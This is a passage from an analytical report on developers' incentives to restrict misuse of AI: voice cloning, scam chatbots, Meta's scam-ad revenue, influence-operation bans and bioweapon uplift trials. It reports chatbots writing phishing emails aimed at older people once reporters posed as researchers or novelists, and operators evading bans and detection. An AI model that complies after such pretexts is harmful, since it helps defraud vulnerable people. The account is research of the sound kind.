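ElevenLabs has grown rapidly with its restrictions in place. ElevenLabs (2026) announced that its valuation had risen from $1.1 billion in January 2024 to $22 billion in September 2026, double its February valuation. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, put its revenue at a reported $600 million in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, reported that by November its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, was $700 million, and that it was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $33 billion.

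The company grew even with a paywall, a list of blocked voices and occasional suspensions. That growth doesn't show that a strict consent check would cost the company little, because Consumer Reports could still make a clone without one in March 2025. It is better evidence that the restrictions were light.

A stricter check may be affordable too. Large organisations provided 55% of revenue in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, according to ElevenLabs (2026). Many of them use its voices for customer service, and a company that hires an actor for this can ask the actor to read a script. At that share, the other customers would account for $315 million of the $700 million. If they all had to pass a spoken check and 5% of that revenue disappeared as a result, ElevenLabs would lose about $16 million a year. If the July and November figures are comparable, it was adding that much about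 every three weeks.

The loss may matter more to the company's owners. At a $33 billion valuation, investors would be paying about 47 times its yearly revenue, so losing $16 million of that revenue could lower the valuation by roughly $740 million. A young company can therefore have a strong reason to avoid inconveniencing its customers even slightly, although the $5 it earns from a scammer hardly matters.

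The shift towards large customers could also give developers more reason to restrict voice cloning. ElevenLabs says five of the world's ten largest insurers use its technology. Financial companies are also targets of voice fraud, and Hassan noted that cloned voices have got past banks' voice checks. A bank that loses money this way can trace the audio more easily than a family can, and it can threaten to cancel a large contract. But it will mainly want to protect its own accounts, and a developer could satisfy it with better detection software while still letting strangers clone a grandson's voice.

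## Chatbots, scam advertising and online fraud

Cloned voices account for a small part of the online fraud that victims connect with AI. In 2025 Americans reported losing just over $5 million to scammers who posed as a relative in distress, but $632 million to fake investments that involved AI in some way. Investment scams depend mostly on writing, and chatbots are good at producing the profiles, advertisements and long exchanges of friendly messages that scammers need. Chatbot developers have little commercial reason to prevent this misuse, because a fraudulent message can look exactly like an honest one.

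### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises what people told the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They filed just over a million complaints and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
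|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and fake relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs and applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

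The FBI's full breakdown of the AI losses by type adds up to only about $799 million, so the shares for individual types may be slightly low.

The tag is a poor measure of what AI did. It misses victims who never suspected a chatbot, because they won't mention one, and it would include someone who put money into a fake company that promised profits from an "AI trading program", even if a person wrote every message. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and cites the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud. But the gap doesn't prove this, because people ran investment scams long before chatbots existed and some still do so without them.

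Many victims also never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's count scaled up, with the same weaknesses, rather than a separate measurement.

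None of these figures is broken down by developer, and it is hard to see how they could be. When a scammer copies text from a chatbot into a messaging app, nothing in the text identifies the chatbot. He may also use one model to translate and another to make a profile picture. Even if the police seized his accounts, they would have to work out how much he would have stolen without the chatbot. So *s*, the share of harm that the developer pays for, is probably even lower for text than for images or voices.

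### What a chatbot does for a scammer

Americans lost $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025, more than to any other type of fraud in the FBI's count. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams from guarded compounds, using trafficked people as forced labour. A worker contacts a stranger by text message or on a dating app, moves the conversation to a private chat and recommends a trading site that displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear.

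Online scamming is mostly conversation, often in a language the worker barely speaks. In a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), three former forced labourers said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions credibly. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, said ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most.

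Three witnesses' accounts can't show how common this is, but they match the FBI's description of investment scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that people were using Claude to make their messages more believable, and that scammers increasingly used AI at every stage of a fraud. Anthropic had banned some who tried to run phishing campaigns. OpenAI also says its investigators look for scammers and cut off their access.

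How much a chatbot helps a scam worker depends on the task. Ordinary translation software can already turn a message into passable English. A chatbot helps more when the worker has to keep up an invented personality for weeks and answer unexpected questions about it.

As with voice cloning, the fees scammers pay to developers are trivial compared with their victims' losses. The average reported loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, and a year's subscription at the imaginary developer's price would cost 0.3% of that.

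### Phishing emails on request

In September 2025 Reuters published a test of how readily chatbots help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, payment details or money. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI for emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote an appeal from an invented charity, the Silver Hearts Foundation, and offered a more urgent ending without being asked. The others mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but complied after mild persuasion or when a reporter claimed to be a phishing researcher or a novelist.

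The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same with a request supposedly for a novel, while Claude and Gemini kept refusing it. An inconsistent filter gives little protection against someone willing to ask again. If a chatbot refuses a request four times in five, a scammer who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting the email.

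Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested the emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The reporters chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and Heiding sent several to each volunteer. The test excluded Gemini's emails because the group was small. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. Five of the emails got clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude.

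Eleven per cent of 108 is about 12 people, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Clicking on a link also does not necessarily lead to losing money. The result does not show that AI makes phishing more persuasive, because the volunteers received no human-written emails for comparison. In an earlier study of university students, Heiding found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could work as well as those written by humans.

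The Reuters rate is not directly comparable with a lower figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent. Proofpoint counted emails, while Reuters counted people, each of whom had received several. If every volunteer received three emails and each of the 12 who clicked did so once, fewer than 4% of the emails succeeded. The chatbot's advantage may therefore be mainly cost, since it can produce endless versions of an email for almost nothing.

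Google said it retrained Gemini after Reuters shared the results with it. All six companies' products have changed since 2025, so the same requests might fail today. But such publicity mainly encourages developers to fix the examples journalists have found.

### Why honest customers make filtering expensive

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters about three layers of protection. Filters check the request before it reaches the model, training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and more filters check the answer. Willner called these defences against fraud "deeply imperfect" because they block honest requests and let harmful ones through. He said companies have to balance the two kinds of mistake to stay competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company with the loosest rules has an advantage in attracting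 users.

The Silver Hearts email shows why the mistakes are hard to avoid. It offered companionship for lonely older people and invited the reader to click for more. A real charity could send the same email, but this one was fraudulent because the charity didn't exist, and a filter can't detect that from the text.

Suppose the imaginary developer's customers request a million sales, fundraising and customer-service messages a month, and 1% of these are for fraud. A strict filter blocks 90% of the fraudulent requests (9,000) and 5% of the honest ones (49,500). If one in twenty of these false refusals makes a customer cancel, the developer loses 2,475 subscribers in the first month, and with them about $25,000 in monthly fees. At that rate, its monthly revenue will be almost $300,000 lower after a year.

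Suppose also that one in a thousand of the blocked fraudulent messages would have led to a theft of $20,000. The filter then prevents $180,000 of harm a month, but from the eighth month the developer loses more than that in fees. So even a developer that paid for every theft would eventually lose money by running this filter. In the nudification example, by contrast, the harm was 125 times the cost of stopping it. For fraudulent text, raising *s* may achieve little until developers have a more precise filter.

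A narrower filter could refuse only requests that openly describe a fraud. It would annoy few honest people, but scammers would soon learn to leave out their purpose. Developers can learn more from an account's behaviour over several weeks, which might show one user courting dozens of strangers under different names.

The law did little to change these incentives when Reuters ran its test. Texas, for example, had just made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but the Texas law doesn't make AI providers liable. Banks have more reason to object. A JPMorgan Chase spokesperson told Reuters that the bank was spending billions to protect customers and prevent financial crime, and that technology companies should make similar investments.

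### Meta's calculations about scam advertisements

The best-documented example of a company weighing fraud against revenue comes from Meta, acting as an advertising platform rather than a model developer. Reuters described Meta's internal documents in late 2025, in stories collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Ads that showed clear signs of being scams brought in about $7 billion a year.

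Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold implies that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in business. Meta charged suspected scammers who fell below the threshold more for their ads. Like X's paywall for Grok, this discouraged some misusers and earned more from those who stayed. Meta says that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

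In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, that revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators. The same document says Meta's leadership decided to act only when regulation was imminent.

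Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a newer figure. He also denied that the 0.15% figure was a hard limit or that Meta acted only when forced. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

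Stone has a point about the limit, which can't have governed everything Meta did about scams. The company also planned to reduce the illicit share of its revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would have cost it far more than 0.15% of revenue unless other advertisers replaced the lost revenue.

Chinese businesses spent $18.4 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at users outside China, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team reduced the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Those ten percentage points of revenue were worth about $1.8 billion a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

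The comparison with chatbots is limited because Meta earned so much from scammers. Advertising is one of a scammer's main expenses, while a chatbot costs very little, so *M*, the revenue from misusers, was billions of dollars for Meta and is close to nothing for a developer. But both kinds of company risk blocking honest customers, and the 95% threshold shows how much that risk can influence a company's decisions.

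Meta also had stronger reasons to act than a chatbot developer has, because the ads deceived its own users, who could leave and who knew where they had seen the ads. Even so, in 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. It told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these could upset public figures and advertisers. ElevenLabs likewise protected famous people's voices before those of ordinary people.

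Meta sometimes supplies the AI as well. When Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, placed test ads that suggested a return of 10% a week, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined them, but a scammer could have accepted them immediately. In October 2026 Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that the company had helped create scam ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

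### Checking who the advertisers are

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta's response didn't satisfy regulators, so in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

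The threat worked even though the fines were small. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, while ads that broke Meta's rules had been bringing in about $342 million a year there. Unlike Minnesota's law, which has no safe harbour, Taiwan's penalty applies to scam ads from unverified advertisers, so a platform knows how to avoid it.

Estimates of how much verification reduces scam ads vary widely. Taiwan's digital ministry said that ads for investment scams had fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The ministry counted only two kinds of scam, and it had also introduced its own scanning system and a site where citizens could report ads, so Meta's figure is probably the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

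Much of the harm moved to other countries. Scammers often advertise in several markets at once, and when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its software showed them more often elsewhere. Staff noted that the revenue was "rerouted" and that the harm would follow it. This displacement within one company made the restriction cheaper for Meta, which recovered much of the lost income. The staff concluded that verification would only relocate scams unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

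Meta estimated that it could introduce advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks, but it decided not to verify all advertisers voluntarily. Its estimates can be compared with the break-even rule.

| Term | Meta's estimate |
|---|---|
| *F*: verifying all advertisers | about $2 billion |
| *M* + *L*: revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level |
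| Fines expected for scam ads | up to $1 billion |
| Liability for users' losses, if Europe and Britain imposed it | up to $9.3 billion |

Verifying advertisers worldwide could therefore cost Meta up to $9.9 billion, about ten times the expected fines. A duty to compensate victims would give Meta a much stronger incentive to verify than fines do. If verification prevented 29% of the losses for which Meta was liable in Europe and Britain, it would save the company up to $2.7 billion. If those markets accounted for a quarter of the worldwide cost, verifying advertisers there would cost at most $2.5 billion, so Meta would save slightly more than it spent. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different documents and may cover different periods.

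Google's experience suggests that a large advertising business can afford to verify its advertisers. Google began verifying them in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90%. Stone said verified advertisers now provide 70% of Meta's revenue, but that verification is "not a silver bullet". Determined scammers can get around the checks. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers were already using AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them.

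Regulators also need to be able to find scam ads. In 2024 Japanese officials were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads. Officials then saw fewer scams, and Japan didn't require verification. Stone replied that Meta removes such ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That helps users, but it makes the remaining ads harder for regulators to find.

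An identity check would do less to stop scammers from using chatbots than from advertising on Facebook. A scammer has to go through Meta to place a Facebook ad, but he can copy text from a free chatbot account, a friend's account or an open-weight model.

### Europe's case against Meta

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission describes millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU had seen billions of times. Some showed AI-generated public figures claiming to have made money from bogus investments (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers properly, make scams easier to report and work more closely with banks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels charges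 Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Meta rejects the findings and can respond before any final decision.

In September, three American users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued Meta over its ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

At Meta's 2024 revenue, the Act's maximum fine would be $9.9 billion, equal to Meta's highest estimate of the cost of worldwide verification. But the Commission has fined platforms only twice under the Act, €120 million for X and €200 million for Temu. At the late-2024 rate, Meta would earn €200 million from its most suspicious ads in about two weeks.

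## Covert influence operations and account bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. A voter who reads a hundred angry comments about a politician may never learn that one person produced them all, whereas people who lose their savings to a scam on Facebook at least know that they lost money.

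The third parties are readers who mistake invented commentators, experts or journalists for real ones, and everyone affected by what those readers decide. The total harm may be large, but each person's part is too small to sue over, and nobody could prove that a particular post changed a particular vote. So the developer's share of the harm, *s*, is even closer to zero than for fraud.

A few victims are easier to identify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers said they had been falsely listed as affiliates of the International Burke Institute, a think tank that Russian operators promoted with ChatGPT. Its website credited an Australian food scientist with an article on migration that other people had written. ChatGPT wrote only social media posts advertising the site, and OpenAI found that 34 of the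 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. The food scientist might therefore have a claim against the institute, but hardly one against OpenAI.

### How a developer finds an operation

A request for ten comments criticising a government doesn't prove that a user is running a covert influence operation, because a real campaigner might ask for the same thing. OpenAI (2025) therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange with the model separately.

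Many investigations start with a tip. Meta tipped off OpenAI about a Russian account that wrote articles about African politics, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned after an earlier ban. Anthropic then found a Claude account that produced political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

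Investigators next examine what the account has asked for, in which language and at what hours. Some operators reveal themselves through their requests. Those behind the Burke Institute asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written their posts. Others asked it to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

The investigators then search the internet for the text the model generated. An exact match identifies the account that posted it, and shared infrastructure can lead to other accounts. For example, several Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets had administrators in Russia.

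Finally, the developer bans the accounts, trains its automated systems to detect similar behaviour, and sends names and web addresses to other companies or the authorities.

### A false research centre in Latin America

The most successful operation that OpenAI has disclosed was Russian and worked through the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was fictitious, but it employed real local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports about wages and decisions to hire and fire staff, and OpenAI used these reports to work out who was in charge.

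The employees produced most of the centre's research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes one clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial, which shows that officials thought the claim had spread, but not how many people believed it.

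OpenAI noticed that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. It did not name a Russian agency as responsible.

### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the user's plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents and accusations that Takaichi was on the far right. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

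The campaign reached very few people. OpenAI found its hashtag on several platforms, but its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The user's other reports described a much larger programme, with 300 operators in one province alone. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Much of this work aimed to intimidate Chinese dissidents, and such posts can frighten their target even if nobody else reads them. For example, operators had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, an activist who was alive.

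### Rating the reach

Both companies rate operations on a six-point scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). A Category 1 operation stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it spreads to either more platforms or more communities, and in Category 3, to several of both. In Category 4, mainstream media pick it up. In Category 5, influential people amplify it, and in Category 6, it calls for violence or provokes a policy response.

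Brookings explains that the scale lets analysts rate an operation without measuring whether anyone changed their behaviour. This makes it practical, but a high rating doesn't prove that the operation persuaded anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that want to go viral better than those that don't. The harassment of Jie and testimony written for a handful of diplomats are examples of the second kind.

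Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add the material without permission. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

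| Operation | Developer | Main use of the model | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | No sign of real readers | 1 |
| Stop News (Russia) | OpenAI | Articles and video scripts | 172 followers on X, 255,000 views on YouTube | 2 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI | Posts promoting a website | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
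| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (United Arab Emirates) | Anthropic | False reports, testimony and profiles of politicians | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | OpenAI | Articles and pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Social Research Center (Russia) | OpenAI | Forged documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

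### Why companies look for these customers

These customers are worth very little to a developer. Suppose that an operation has 50 accounts with the imaginary developer, each paying $10 a month. *M* is then $6,000 a year. An investigator paid $250,000 a year would cost more than 40 such operations bring in. The developer would also lose few legitimate customers, because staff who examine an account before banning it make fewer mistakes than a filter that judges every request. But some customers may dislike the idea of employees reading their conversations.

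Banning an account costs a developer little, but finding accounts to ban is expensive. Because *s* is near zero, the break-even rule implies that the search isn't worthwhile. Publishing the results can also bring ridicule. When OpenAI disclosed that a Chinese operation had tried to stir up Americans against data centres, PC Gamer remarked that the operation had achieved "basically nothing".

That operation did give OpenAI a reason of its own to act, because OpenAI was one of the victims, which is unusual for a developer in a misuse case. The operators spread anger about the buildings AI companies depend on and false rumours that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI argued that an attack on a company in a strategically important industry should raise concerns.

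In other cases, part of the reason may be that the same investigators can look for several kinds of misuse, which lowers the extra cost of looking for propagandists. OpenAI's reports also cover romance scams and hacking. One practical reason for the work, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is that each operation the company disrupts helps it improve its defences.

Reputation probably matters more when a developer decides whether to publish. A developer that discloses an operation can present itself as the company that stopped it. If a journalist or another company finds the operation first, the developer looks careless, as ElevenLabs did after the fake Biden call. Anthropic gives a moral reason, saying it has a responsibility to disclose malicious uses of its services.

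The companies may also want good relations with governments. Both have exposed campaigns from Russia, China or Iran, and American officials presumably welcome this. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. But a wish to please the American government would not by itself easily explain why Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner.

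Staff views are harder to assess. An Anthropic job advertisement reposted by Jobverse sought someone to investigate influence operations full-time. People who take such jobs would probably object if the company abandoned the work, but that doesn't show that staff pressure started it.

### What the bans achieved

Operators often continue after they are banned. OpenAI first acted against the Stop News operation in 2024, but by the following year its operators were using ChatGPT again. They also used other companies' tools to make videos of an artificial newsreader praising Russia. In some cases they had ChatGPT write the prompts for another company's video model. A ban by one company therefore interrupted only part of their work.

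The exposure seems to have changed the operation. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM's finding that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators could have obtained images elsewhere, so they may have decided that AI-generated ones made them too easy to recognise. Their audience was small in any case. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone re-shared them or that the media cited them.

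The campaign against Takaichi is the clearest case of displacement. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop it, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have generated the posts that investigators later found. The same user's reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the police could run on their own computers. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that some actors moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. The article is about surveillance, but propagandists can switch at least as easily because writing hostile comments doesn't require a leading model.

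Bans may also push the more careful operators to work where developers can't see them. OpenAI learned about the Chinese programme because one of its members used ChatGPT to edit his reports. If the police had done all of this work on their own computers, no developer would have seen the reports. But letting such operators stay would mean helping with their campaigns, which a developer would find hard to defend to the people being harassed.

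The bans probably do more good through the information they produce than by cutting off access to a chatbot. Once investigators have connected a model's output to particular pages and websites, social networks can remove the accounts and editors can stop accepting the articles. This disrupts the propaganda's distribution, which is harder to replace than a chatbot.

### How much the models helped

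One Russian operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote all six from the same prompt, the difference in views probably had much more to do with the accounts than with the writing.

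This suggests that an operator with no audience gains little from better text. It doesn't show whether AI-written propaganda is more persuasive than human propaganda, because there were no human-written tweets to compare and views don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

AI's effect on output varied. Iran's seven fake journalists placed nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, or about seven a month. One competent writer could have managed that without a chatbot, although ChatGPT may have helped polish the articles and pitch them to editors. One outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments. OpenAI wrote in its report that both this operation and the Russian one closely resembled operations from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier.

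AI mattered more for repetitive work. In Kenya, the operator decided what to say and used Claude mainly to produce it in bulk. Anthropic also described a campaign in which people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live conversations in his name. A person could do this too, but not with so many contacts at once. Claude therefore probably provided more uplift, or extra ability to cause harm, for impersonation than for writing articles.

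### What developers disclose

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own customers, and it covers only operations they detected. Clumsy operators are easier to catch, which may make influence operations look less effective than they are. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. OpenAI did publish a Category 5 case, which it might have left out if it wanted only flattering examples.

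OpenAI reports more often than Anthropic. It published findings in February, June, August and October 2026. Anthropic published three reports in 2025, then a single report in September 2026 covering December 2025 to August 2026. That report is broader than OpenAI's, covering seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development. Both companies explain how an operation worked and how far it spread, but OpenAI often writes of "a cluster" or "a set" of banned accounts without giving a number. Outsiders therefore can't tell what proportion of misusers OpenAI catches, or whether the problem is growing.

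Meta has published similar findings about its social networks. In 2023 it linked Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI later connected the ChatGPT user's reports to the same network. The developer of an open-weight model can't publish anything comparable about copies that people run privately.

A developer that reports no influence operations may have few customers running them, or may not be looking for them. Publishing findings can therefore make a careful company look worse than a negligent one. Requiring every developer that hosts its models to report how many accounts it investigated and banned would reduce that disadvantage, though a developer could still keep its numbers low by employing fewer investigators.

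## Filters against help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a filter that blocks certain requests for help with biological and other weapons. OpenAI added similar safeguards that July, with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted on a forecast of harm, based partly on experiments that measure uplift. No biological attack appears to have involved a chatbot's help, whereas X restricted Grok after thousands of people had found altered pictures of themselves online.

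### Plans written in two days

To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and set both the same task. The second group is essential because textbooks and scientific papers already contain much biology. Even if a model's answers look alarming, it provides no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would find.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before releasing its Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how often they refused.

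People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing by the internet group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger.

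That caution was reasonable, because the groups were too small to give a precise ratio. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could range from 1.3 to 6.3. The ratio also depends heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had scored 20%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been about 3.2, above the lower threshold. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, below the upper threshold of 5.

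Every participant's plan contained critical failures. A real attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and persistence, as Anthropic acknowledges. But a real attacker could spend far longer than two days on the plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy. If tacit knowledge matters enough, a chatbot can improve a novice's plan without bringing him closer to a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small pilot in 2024 in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well.

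*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment by the research organisation Active Site on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and limited the other 76 to the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were formed, in how to use a chatbot.

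Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. For example, 69% of the people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit.

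Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models became somewhat less confident in them, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In one task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41% rather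 than 21%.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, though how much more is uncertain. The 29 who chose correctly may have been the most careful in the group, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

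### Novices at a computer

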